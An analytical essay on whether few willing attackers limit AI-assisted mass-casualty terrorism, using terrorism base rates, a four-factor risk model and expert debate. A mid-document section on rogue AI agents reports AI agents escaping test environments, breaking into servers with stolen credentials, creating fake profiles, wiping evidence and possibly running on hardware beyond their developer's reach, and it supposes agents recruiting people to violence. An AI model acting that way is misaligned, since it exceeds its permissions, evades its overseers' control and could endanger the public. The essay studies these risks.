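# Scarcity of willing attackers as the limit on AI-assisted mass-casualty terrorism

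## The claim and the terms it depends on

A mass-casualty attack is an attack meant to kill many people indiscriminately. Such attacks are rare, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that people who would like to kill on that scale mostly lack the knowledge, money or organisation to do it. The other is that hardly anyone wants to. The answer matters to AI companies, several of which test whether their systems could help an attacker. An AI system mainly supplies knowledge and planning, which is dangerous if attackers lack those, but if the shortage is of people who want to attack, better knowledge reaches almost nobody who would misuse it.

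Rates of terrorism and homicide make the motive explanation plausible. According to a count in Time, an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States has been about one in four million per year since 1970. The US homicide rate is 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, and Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes the wish to kill hundreds of thousands of people indiscriminately as far rarer. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because they are busy.

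The claim is strongest when applied to people who already have the skill. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them this way. On this view, a lack of skill cannot be what keeps attacks rare, and an AI system that gave a layman a biologist's competence would usually produce another competent person with no wish to attack.

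People who finish a doctorate, however, are not a random sample of humanity, so a low rate of violence among them tells us little about the rate among people who have never worked in a laboratory. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about this second group, the "malicious (but otherwise average) people" to whom AI would give intelligence. Batalis also conceded that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier. Although Manheim thinks terrorists are few, he would still keep the microbiology of infectious disease out of AI training data.

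### Three sizes of attack

The number of people willing to attack depends on how many deaths they would have to want, so it helps to separate attacks that kill tens of people from those that kill hundreds to thousands and those that kill tens of thousands or more.

The San Bernardino shooting of 2015 killed 14 people, which puts it in the tens. The Paris attacks of the same year (130 dead), the Oklahoma City bombing (168) and the attacks of 11 September 2001 (nearly 3,000) fall in the hundreds to thousands. No terrorist has killed tens of thousands in one attack. Righetti studies the possibility of such an attack, and counts an attack as an epidemic if it causes at least 10,000 deaths. The study covers very small groups and lone actors, meaning people who plan and attack without direction from an organisation.

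The pool is the people who would seriously attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year. Each size of attack has its own pool, which presumably shrinks as the size grows, since someone prepared to shoot into a crowd may be unwilling to spread a disease that could reach their own family. The number of would-be shooters is therefore not a substitute for the number of people who would start an epidemic.

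Death tolls are a poor guide to how many people attackers wanted to kill. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands, so its members should be counted among attackers willing to kill on a larger scale than the toll suggests. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, makes a related point about conventional attacks. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing (five dead, by its count) with Oklahoma City, and San Bernardino with Paris, and attributes the difference in lethality within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics.

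Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and Breaking Defense names incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed plots. This counts against scarce motive as the limit on smaller attacks, because willing attackers exist and many of them are incompetent. The case for scarce motive is much stronger for attacks meant to kill tens of thousands, which very few people have clearly attempted.

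The latent pool consists of people who do not attempt an attack today but would if it became easier. Transformer asks whether the typical American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties with no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he had the chance. If some of these men would, they belong to the latent pool for a much larger kind of attack, and records of past attempts at such attacks will not include them.

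### The four-factor model

A simple product ties these terms together:

expected successful attacks per year = population × willingness rate × share who persist × share who succeed

The willingness rate is the share of a population that is in the pool in a given year. The share who persist is the fraction of the pool that keeps going until an attack is ready, and the share who succeed is the fraction of those people whose attack works. Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system, raises the share who succeed.

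Suppose, using invented round numbers, that one person in 10 million is willing in a given year. A population of 100 million then has 10 willing people. If 20% of them persist, 2 remain. If 10% of those succeed, the model gives 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years.

Righetti's model is the nearest precedent, though it has more terms. It multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by their chances of laboratory and operational success, a "radicalization rate", the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. The radicalization rate corresponds to the willingness rate and counts people who would put in at least roughly a month of effort within the year. Righetti treats persistence separately, as part of the estimate of laboratory success. Of the people who put in a month, Righetti estimates that 32% would last three months, 16%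 six months and 8% a year, with a range of 2% to 30% for the last figure. Righetti suggests that many would stop because easier ways to attack exist.

The statement that "very few people are willing" means little without a definition of how much effort counts as a serious attempt. If the threshold rises from a month of effort to a year, Righetti's central estimate implies that the pool shrinks to about a twelfth of its former size. But the share who persist rises by the same factor, so the expected number of attacks does not change.

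The factors also depend on one another. Experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's draft pointed out that anyone who can complete the laboratory work is probably better than average at the rest of the plot. Multiplying success rates for the general public would therefore understate the danger from the few who get that far.

Of the four factors, the willingness rate is the hardest to measure, because the acts are so rare. Researchers express it per person-year, meaning one person observed for one year. They start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a population over a given period. When the event has hardly ever happened, they estimate its rate from a reference class, which is a set of comparable past events. Righetti's reference classes include mass shootings, pilot suicides and assassination attempts on US presidents. The resulting estimates differ widely.

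### What "binding" can mean

A binding constraint is the factor that limits how many attacks happen, so that easing the others changes little. In a workshop with ten bicycle frames and a thousand wheels, the binding constraint is the number of frames, because more wheels will not give it an eleventh bicycle. The four-factor model instead multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, however small the others are.

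| Change to the example (all numbers invented) | People in the pool per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.2 |
| Willingness rate doubles | 20 | 0.4 |
| Share who succeed doubles | 10 | 0.4 |
| Everyone in the pool persists and succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Willingness rate falls to a hundredth | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Willingness rate falls to a hundredth, and everyone in the pool persists and succeeds | 0.1 | 0.1 |

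So anyone who calls scarce motive the binding constraint must mean something more specific, and there are two candidates.

One is that the pool is usually empty: willing people are so few that most years have none. If people come to the idea independently of each other, and the pool averages λ people a year, then the share of years with nobody in it is e^(−λ). At an average of 0.1, about 90% of years are empty. At an average of 10, an empty year comes along about once in 22,000. Empty years are the majority only while the average stays below about 0.7. For a country of 340 million, roughly the size of the United States, that requires a willingness rate under one in 490 million; for the whole world it requires a rate under about one in 12 billion. The same rate can leave one country's pool empty in most years while the world's pool almost never is. (Copycats and groups break the assumption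 of independence. They bunch willing people together, which makes for more empty years and also for worse ones.)

The worldwide pool of people willing to carry out attacks that kill tens is not empty, because such attacks happen every year, but the pool for attacks that kill tens of thousands could be empty. The relevant evidence is the record of attempts, including failed and foiled ones, because a count of successful attacks would miss willing people who failed or were stopped. Even if the pool is usually empty, AI assistance could still matter. In the last two rows of the table, the pool is empty nine years in ten, yet perfect assistance raises the rate of attacks from one in 500 years to one in ten years. Whether that increase is small depends on how many people each attack would kill.

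The other candidate is that the pool is fixed, meaning that persistence and success can change but willingness cannot. The number of people who try then sets a ceiling on the number of attacks. That ceiling is reassuring only if it is low or if attacks are already close to it. In the starting case the ceiling is 10 attacks a year and the actual figure is 0.2, so uplift could multiply attacks fiftyfold without anyone new becoming willing. A sceptic who relies on a fixed pool must therefore also show that the pool is small or that AI will not do much for the people already in it.

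The pool of willing attackers may also not be fixed. In the scenario where AI coaches novices through the technical work and the planning, Righetti doubles the radicalization rate for people with science degrees below the doctorate and for people without a science degree, but keeps the rate for biology PhDs the same. Three kinds of evidence would test whether the pool can grow: how often human recruiters turn a stranger into an attacker, whether extremists take up harder methods once those become easier, and how well AI systems persuade.

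### Local models and persistent agents

An uncensored local model is a downloaded AI model with its refusals removed. It can help a user persist with an attack and succeed. It may also bring in some of the latent pool, because an attack that looks feasible will tempt people who would once have dismissed the idea. But the model acts only when asked, and the person asking already had some interest in violence.

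A persistent rogue AI agent is an AI system that keeps running outside anyone's control and can start contact with people itself. It would not depend on finding willing users, because it could seek out people who have never considered an attack and try to persuade them, which could raise the willingness rate. A finding that local models add little danger because willing users are scarce would therefore not apply to such agents. How much an agent could raise the willingness rate would depend partly on the conversion rate, the share of people approached by a recruiter who go on to attempt an attack.

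The absence of a human operator matters to this definition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, excludes systems that human attackers direct. An extremist group could run an agent that looks for recruits, but the police would then have a group to look for. In practice, the distinction may be unclear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" both for systems released on purpose and for systems that escaped, and notes that either kind might hold cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts.

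### Whether such agents exist in 2026

AI agents have escaped their test environments and acted on the open internet, but nobody has yet shown one that can keep itself running for long with no one able to switch it off.

In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) also describes OpenAI agents using a public wiki as a shared message board. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though most of the finds are a handful of posts and much of the material is unconfirmed. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught agents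 under test creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and wiping the evidence, and that the institute said some of this activity was aimed at real people and organisations. A recruiting agent would need fake profiles, but none of these reports describes an agent trying to talk anyone into violence.

Some experts object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents did exactly what their training rewarded, inside badly secured test environments. He may well be right, but this matters less here than in debates about AI motives. An agent pursuing a badly specified human goal could still contact people, and the important question is whether anyone could stop it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that an agent might get beyond its developer's reach by arranging to run on outside hardware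 that the developer cannot unplug.

Sourbut (2026), writing in October in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, lists full escape of this sort as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they found point in opposite directions. Their assessment covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Model size is one practical obstacle. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot yet copy itself around the internet because of the computing resources it needs.

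Smaller systems may not face that obstacle. In late October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that, instead of recruiting people, searches for exposed language models and hijacks them to mine cryptocurrency. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who expects many rogue agents within a few years but doubts that the outcome will be anywhere near as catastrophic as people predict.

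## Why sceptics say terrorists are few

The best-known argument that terrorists are scarce starts from a death rate. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, who studies infrastructure risk at the University of Newcastle in Australia, made this argument in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018). Terrorists of all ideologies killed 3,463 people in the United States between 1970 and 2016, including the victims of 9/11. That is about 74 deaths a year, in line with Time's figure of a one in four million annual risk of being killed. Mueller and Stewart compare this risk with more familiar dangers.

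| Cause of death in the United States | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident | 2014 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Homicide | 2014 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2011 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Car accident involving deer | 2012 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Terrorism | 1970–2016 | 1 in 4 million |
| Lightning | 2006–2015 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Mass public shooting other than terrorism | 1999–2013 | 1 in 10 million |
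| Terrorism | 2002–2016 | 1 in 39 million |

Mueller and Stewart argue that terrorism is rare "outside war zones" mainly because such places contain hardly any terrorists. They reason that crowds and unguarded buildings are everywhere and attacking them takes little skill, so if many people wanted to commit terrorism, there would be far more of it. They add that terrorism seldom achieves anything politically, and that some would-be terrorists may have noticed this and given up.

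The sceptics' low numbers exclude war zones and describe peaceful countries in ordinary times. In Northern Ireland, which went through decades of armed conflict, terrorists killed about one person in 52,000 each year between 1970 and 2015, more than 75 times the American rate. Better organisation explains some of that gap, but far more people in Northern Ireland must also have been willing to attack.

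### The recruits who did not come

Charles Kurzman, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, counts the people who join terrorist plots instead of the deaths. His book *The Missing Martyrs* (2011) asks why so few Muslims joined al-Qaeda and similar groups after 9/11. At the time, US intelligence officials told reporters that between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were loose in the country. Mueller recalls in *Getting Real on the Terrorism Threat to the United States* (2016) that they never materialised. In *Where are all the Islamic terrorists?* (2011), Kurzman estimated that fewer than 200 of about two million Muslim-Americans had joined terrorist plots over the previous decade. He gives a figure of about 200 plotters a year for Western Europe, which has roughly five times as many Muslims.

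Some of the best evidence comes from jihadists' own complaints. Kurzman studied their websites and, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, found far more complaints about lukewarm fellow Muslims than boasts about victories. These complaints are more direct evidence of motive than a death toll, because they concern people who heard the jihadists' appeals and declined to join.

Bernard Haykel, reviewing the book for the New York Times, objected that terrorists look scarce only if one concentrates on the United States and ignores Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where suicide bombers had been plentiful. Kurzman agreed that those three countries accounted for most of the world's attacks since 9/11, but replied that deaths from terrorism everywhere else had been lower after 2001 than in the years before. He thus answered the charge of looking only at the United States, but also conceded that willing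 attackers can be plentiful where conditions favour them.

Kurzman's numbers also cover only one ideology, Islamism. They leave out attackers like the Oslo bomber of July 2011, who was not a Muslim, although a journalist called Kurzman after the bombing to ask why al-Qaeda had attacked Norway.

The number of extremists can also change quickly within one country. Kurzman's annual reports, which run to *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* (2026), recorded a peak of 90 cases in 2015 and only seven in 2020. Most of the people in the 2015 cases had travelled, or tried to travel, to join militants based in Syria and were not planning attacks at home. Terrorism experts whom Kurzman surveyed between those years attributed the decline partly to the Islamic State's loss of territory and to weaker online recruitment. A thirteenfold fall in five years, in much the same population,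 is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of willing people.

### Attacks and deaths in 2025

Terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2,944 incidents in 2025, the lowest figures since 2007, according to *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), the Institute for Economics & Peace's announcement of its annual Global Terrorism Index. More than half of the deaths were in the Sahel, and 1,139 were in Pakistan. Deaths in Western countries rose by 280% to 57, which implies about 15 the year before. A handful of attacks can produce an increase of that size, so it is weak evidence of how many people are willing to carry out attacks.

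The record kept by Europol, the EU's police agency, is more useful because it includes foiled and failed attacks. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. Six people died. Left-wing and anarchist extremists carried out half of the completed attacks, mostly hitting buildings and vehicles and hurting nobody. Police across the EU arrested 486 people for terrorist offences, but many of the arrests were for propaganda or belonging to a banned group. Adding up the offences in Europol's breakdown gives 96 arrests for preparing or committing an attack.

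In the United States, ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots, with 50 people killed. ISD, a research institute that tracks extremism, includes violence driven by personal grievance, so its total covers more than terrorism. The number of incidents rose 27% in a year. Islamic State supporters carried out two of the attacks, their first in the country for eight years, and the authorities disrupted five more plots by them. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors extremism, counted five Islamist incidents in 2025 and another five by 8 September 2026 (ADL 2026). The toll is still very small compared with ordinary violence. By January 2026 Kurzman had counted 159 deaths in the United States from Muslim-American extremism since 9/11, a period with 399,067 murders.

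### Whether counterterrorism explains the low numbers

In a Washington Times review of Kurzman's book, Joshua Sinai objected that attacks may be few because governments spend heavily on stopping them, and predicted that the threat would grow if governments cut back. Kurzman agreed that counterterrorism had saved many lives, but argued that without Muslim communities' commitment to non-violence, the police would have far more plotters to find.

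Mueller and Stewart counted 124 plots by Islamist extremists to attack the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. Of these, 27 went ahead in some form, and ten killed at least one person. The authorities broke up the other 97. Mueller and Stewart judged most of the people behind those 97 plots to be so naive and disorganised that leaving them alone would have raised the yearly death toll from six to perhaps 12 or 18.

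Sceptics also doubt that deterrence explains why attacks are rare. Security has put airliners and military bases out of reach for most terrorists, but somebody determined to kill could choose a different target, and few have. Sceptics don't accept that the police catch only foolish terrorists while clever ones wait to attack, because anyone that clever would know that waiting raises the risk of arrest.

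This answer works well for deaths but less well for the number of willing people, because someone the police arrest was as willing as someone who carried out an attack. Counting only the ten deadly plots would leave out more than nine-tenths of the total. In Europe, too, the authorities foiled 20 of the 33 attacks that Europol lists for 2025, leaving aside left-wing attacks on property. Counterterrorism is clearly keeping down the number of completed attacks there, whatever its effect on the number of people who want to try.

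Mueller and Stewart's reply also relies on the plotters' incompetence, which makes it harder to use in the argument about AI. They quote Brian Jenkins of the research organisation RAND, who said of terrorists in the United States that "their numbers remain small, their determination limp, and their competence poor". Only the first two are about motive. Poor competence is a lack of ability, which AI might reduce. Mueller and Stewart also remark that the plots were especially incoherent when no FBI infiltrator was helping. They take this to show that the plotters were harmless, but it also suggests that some willing people did better once they had help. Kurzman similarly says that the American death toll would have been higher had the perpetrators been more competent, and gives the failed Times Square car bomb as an example.

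Officials often say that they have stopped many more plots than the public knows about. If so, the count of 124 is too low. Dana Priest of the Washington Post heard this claim repeatedly while reporting on the growth of US intelligence. She asked for examples that the paper could print, even in general terms, but received none. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who had followed all the US plots from inside the intelligence community, reported no significant plot that the government had disrupted and kept quiet. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer who worked on transnational threats, dismissed the officials' claim.

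So there were probably not many hidden serious plots, at least in the years these people knew about. But the 124 leave out some people who showed an interest. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the authorities jailed or deported perhaps hundreds of loud-mouthed aspirants on lesser charges because the evidence would not support a terrorism case. They say that many later went free and that none attempted an attack. Most of these people presumably do not belong in the pool, but some may belong in the latent pool, since we would expect a person who finds an attack too difficult to talk about it and do nothing towards it.

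### Whether terrorists will learn

Mueller and Stewart argue that terrorists have mostly not improved their methods. They are answering the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, who complained that bathtubs, unlike terrorists, do not conspire to kill more people. Terrorists do plan, and people who plan can get better at it, but Mueller and Stewart see remarkably little innovation since 9/11 apart from the use of vehicles. One reason is that almost all terrorists in the West are first-timers, so they cannot learn from their own earlier attacks as a burglar can from earlier burglaries.

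Mueller and Stewart also point to forecasts that went wrong. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, but neither event happened.

If Garwin's figure of 20% a year were right, the chance of eleven years without an explosion would be 0.8 to the eleventh power, or about 9%, so his figure was probably far too high. But at 1% a year the chance would be about 90%, so eleven years without an explosion are almost no evidence about whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

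The evidence of slow learning comes from people who did not have AI. An amateur who cannot practise might get from an AI system some of what experience would have taught, and Europol reports that extremists already use AI applications for preliminary research on attacks. In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), Mueller allowed for this kind of change, writing that the low toll could obviously change if terrorists obtained sufficient weapons or devised new tactics for mass killing, and did so routinely.

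### One attack that dominates the average

Of the 3,463 deaths behind the one-in-four-million figure, 2,982 came in 2001. The other 46 years averaged between ten and eleven deaths each. Without 2001, the yearly risk would have been about one in 28 million, and a second attack of that size would have nearly doubled the total. Because the average depends so much on one attack, it is a weak basis for estimating the risk over the next fifty years.

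Statisticians call the distribution of deaths per terrorist attack heavy-tailed: most deadly attacks kill a few people, but the frequency of larger ones falls slowly enough that a single attack can kill more people than thousands of others combined. Adult heights, by contrast, roughly follow a bell curve. They cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. If deaths per attack followed a bell curve, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would almost never happen. A power law is often used to describe the pattern, with the relative frequency of attacks that kill x people proportional to x^(−α). Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put α at about 2.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths, so attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least ten, and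 attacks that kill at least 1,000 are another 25 times rarer.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, and Ryan Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how surprising 9/11 was. They removed 9/11, which they counted as the 2,749 deaths in New York, and drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks. They then fitted a curve to the large attacks in each resample and calculated how likely it was that a history with that many attacks would include at least one as big as 9/11. In their basic power-law version, each deadly attack had a chance of about one in 37,000 of reaching that size. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number of attacks that big is 0.36, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%.

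Clauset and Woodard tried several curves. A log-normal curve gave 11% and a stretched exponential gave 19%. When they also estimated from the data where the tail began, the power law gave 35%, with a 90% confidence interval from 18% to 67%. All of these curves fit the data acceptably. In their *Rejoinder* (2013) to critics, they admit that statistics has no clear way to choose between such models when the models conflict. They lean towards the power law because researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it.

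On these figures, 9/11 was unlikely but not a freak event. Mueller calls it "an aberration, not a harbinger", and points out that fewer than twenty terrorist attacks in the twentieth century killed more than 100 people. Clauset and Woodard would accept that big attacks are rare, but not that 9/11 was in a category of its own. Mueller and Stewart reply to worries about fat tails that tornado deaths can also vary twentyfold from one year to the next without making analysis impossible. That comparison is weak, because the American death toll from terrorism in 2001 was nearly 300 times the average for the other years in their own table.

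Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021, which depended on how many deadly attacks there would be each year.

| Deadly attacks per year worldwide | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in the decade |
|---|---|
| about 400 | 4–12% |
| about 2,000 | 19–46% |
| about 10,000 | 64–94% |

No such attack came, and Kurzman noted in *On the 25th Anniversary of 9/11, Remembering Also the Lives Not Lost* (2026) that attacks on that scale had still not recurred. This fits the first two rows well. The forecasts assume that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same. They also reflect past counterterrorism, since a database of deadly attacks leaves out those that were prevented.

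The table gives the sceptics some support, because fewer attacks mean a smaller chance of a catastrophic one. But it assumes that the shape of the tail stays fixed, so every attack has the same chance of becoming enormous. If AI made attackers more capable, that chance could rise even if the number of attackers stayed the same. The curves are also weak evidence about attacks much larger than any in the data. Extending the basic power law to 10,000 deaths would give roughly a 6% chance over a period like 1968 to 2007, but nobody can check the curve at that size, and the log-normal and stretched exponential curves fall faster.

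### From few attacks to few willing people

The death rates show that terrorists kill few people in peaceful countries, and the attack counts show that they rarely attack. The sceptics conclude that few people are willing to attack, which assumes that most willing people try and that most who try leave a trace. Converting the counts of plotters and arrests into yearly rates gives a rough idea of the scale.

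| Who is counted | Threshold | Number a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim-Americans, decade after 9/11 | joined a terrorist plot | about 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Muslims in Western Europe, same decade | joined a terrorist plot | about 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| EU residents, 2025 | arrested for preparing or committing an attack | 96 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| US residents, 2025 | ISD's attacks and disrupted plots (incidents, not people) | 74 | 1 in 4.6 million |

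The last two rates assume populations of 450 million and 340 million. People could meet any of these thresholds without wanting to kill many people. Kurzman found 25 Muslim-Americans involved in violent terrorism in 2014, but only six of them had planned or used violence inside the United States. The rates also omit anyone who gave up before attracting attention, so in that respect they are minimums. They are low enough to justify the word "few", but they are still at least about a hundred times too high for the American pool to be empty in most years, unless hardly any of these people meant to kill in numbers.

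The argument by elimination works well for attacks that almost anyone could carry out, because if these are still rare, difficulty cannot be the explanation, and a shortage of willing people is the obvious alternative. It does not carry over to attacks meant to kill tens of thousands, because those are hard. Mueller argues that nobody has managed one because nuclear weapons are extraordinarily hard for a small group to make, and biological weapons are extremely hard to deploy and control.

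Death counts don't distinguish failed attacks from a lack of willing attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had about 300 scientists and an estimated budget of $1 billion. By Mueller's account, it tried to attack with biological weapons at least nine times in five years, but these attempts killed nobody and went unnoticed.

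## Why most violent extremists choose simple attacks

Sceptics also argue that most violent people do not want to kill as many people as they could, and that few of those who do would work for months to achieve it. So even if many people were willing to kill, they might not use AI to help with difficult attacks.

### Supporters and aims

In 1975 Brian Jenkins of RAND told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (Jenkins, 1975) argued that terrorists get their power from spreading fear and publicizing a cause, and that most had no interest in widespread destruction. Jenkins thought almost any act connected with the word "nuclear" would bring them fear and publicity, and he did not rule out a hoax. He still wanted governments to develop nuclear safeguards while there was time.

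The remark fitted the groups of its day. Miller's *Catastrophe Update* lists the IRA in Northern Ireland, ETA in Spain, the Red Brigades in Italy and a few others, none of which had killed in large numbers. Some bombers of the 1970s phoned ahead to warn potential victims.

Three decades later, Jenkins explained in *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006) why those groups had held back. They lacked some weapons, but they also restrained themselves. They had a moral code of sorts and a self-image to protect, and they wanted to hold their groups together, avoid alienating the people they claimed to fight for, and avoid public outrage that could lead to a crackdown.

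By then Jenkins had changed his mind about how far terrorists limit their killing. Bruce Hoffman, a former RAND colleague, had challenged his dictum in the 1990s, and Jenkins now wrote that many terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. Long, brutal conflicts had weakened the old restraint, the more squeamish members had dropped out, and groups needed higher body counts to make headlines. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had also replaced political agendas. These causes did not involve new weapons, so the wish to kill on a large scale can grow within a generation without new technology.

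Jenkins thought that jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary, but they still showed some restraint, arguing over whether they could accept Muslim casualties and whether beheadings hurt their cause. Daniel Byman, who directs the terrorism programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian made a similar point in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), writing that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in biological attacks that would kill huge numbers of people. Even the Islamic State has constituents, and it would not want a weapon that harmed many of them.

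This reasoning is most convincing for contagious disease, which no group could stop from spreading to its own side, and less convincing for weapons whose effects stay in one place. The Islamic State, for example, had supporters but still used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s.

The argument also doesn't apply to lone actors, who have no organisation to hold together and often no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian describe radicalised individuals and small cells as the most persistent threat in the United States. If such people choose simple attacks, they must have another reason. Byman and Subrahmanian make a further exception for cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake.

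### Why guns and bombs stay popular

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. They are cheap and usually work. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and repeated testing gives the police more chances to notice. Even the 9/11 attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks.

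*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) reviews two lists of what makes a tool or method attractive to terrorists. One list has nine properties, which include being destructive but also being reliable, easy to obtain, uncomplicated, safe for the user and even enjoyable. Nobody has properly tested either list, but if they are roughly right, making a method more destructive adds little to its appeal while it remains complicated and unreliable.

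Simple attacks have sometimes killed as many people as sophisticated ones, or more. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that their sender was Bruce Ivins, one of the US government's leading researchers on biological weapons. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 killed 14 people. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded group with its own scientists, killed the same number on the Tokyo subway.

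These comparisons show that someone satisfied with dozens of deaths does not need biology or chemistry. They are much weaker evidence about someone who wants thousands, because no lone gunman has come close to that. Ivins may also not be a fair test of what an expert could do. He mailed letters to journalists and politicians, and someone trying to kill as many people as possible would probably not have chosen that method.

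An attacker's choice also depends on how willing he is to risk failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shooting would almost certainly kill ten people, while a far more complicated attack has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 20,000. The complicated attack's expected toll is 20, twice that of the shooting, so an attacker who cared only about expected deaths would choose it. An attacker who wants to be sure of hurting people, or of getting into the news, would choose the shooting. If AI raised the complicated attack's chance of success to one in 100, its expected toll would rise tenfold, but the second attacker would probably still choose the shooting because the complicated attack would have a 99% chance of failure.

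The 80% figure does not show how many attackers would use a more destructive weapon if they could. They may use guns because they prefer them, or because nothing more ambitious is within reach. Glazzard and colleagues, who are sceptical about AI's effect on terrorism, argue, much as Mueller does, that chemical, biological and radiological attacks are rare because the weapons are hard to make and deploy. Al-Qaeda was interested enough to put significant resources into researching such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it never showed a serious ability to use the results.

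Better evidence of preference comes from groups that had a more destructive option and did not use it. Jenkins observes that some terrorists owned accurate surface-to-air missiles for years without using them against airliners outside conflict zones. He overlooks an attempt in Kenya in 2002, when attackers fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner and missed, but one attempt in so many years still suggests that terrorists do not necessarily use the weapons they own.

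Jenkins also criticises analysts for often starting from a weakness in society's defences and inventing a terrorist to exploit it. They come to see the scenario as first possible, then probable, then inevitable, without asking whether a real terrorist would choose that attack. When analysts instead play terrorists and have to plan an operation, the range of likely attacks narrows, because some operations turn out to be unattractive or too hard. The same criticism applies to tests of what an AI system could help an attacker do, because they measure capability but not whether anyone would want to use it.

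### Amodei's "best objection"

Dario Amodei, who worries more than most people about AI and biological weapons, concedes much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he rejected several objections to his view, saying they failed to appreciate how fast AI was improving. He said the best objection, which he had rarely seen anyone raise, is that AI models may be useful for an attack in principle, but the unskilled and disturbed individuals who would benefit most have little inclination to use them that way.

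Amodei gives several reasons why a biological attack might not appeal to violent extremists. It could well infect the attacker, it does not match the military-style fantasies that many violent people have, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. It might also take months even with an AI system guiding every step, and most disturbed individuals do not have the patience for that.

But he considers this "very flimsy protection". Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists are often patient, and he cites the 9/11 hijackers as an example. Advances in biology might also let attackers target a chosen group, which would remove one reason to avoid biological attacks.

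Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years. So he and the sceptics largely agree about the typical violent person but disagree about how much safety to infer from that. That depends partly on how quickly would-be attackers give up.

### How long attackers keep going

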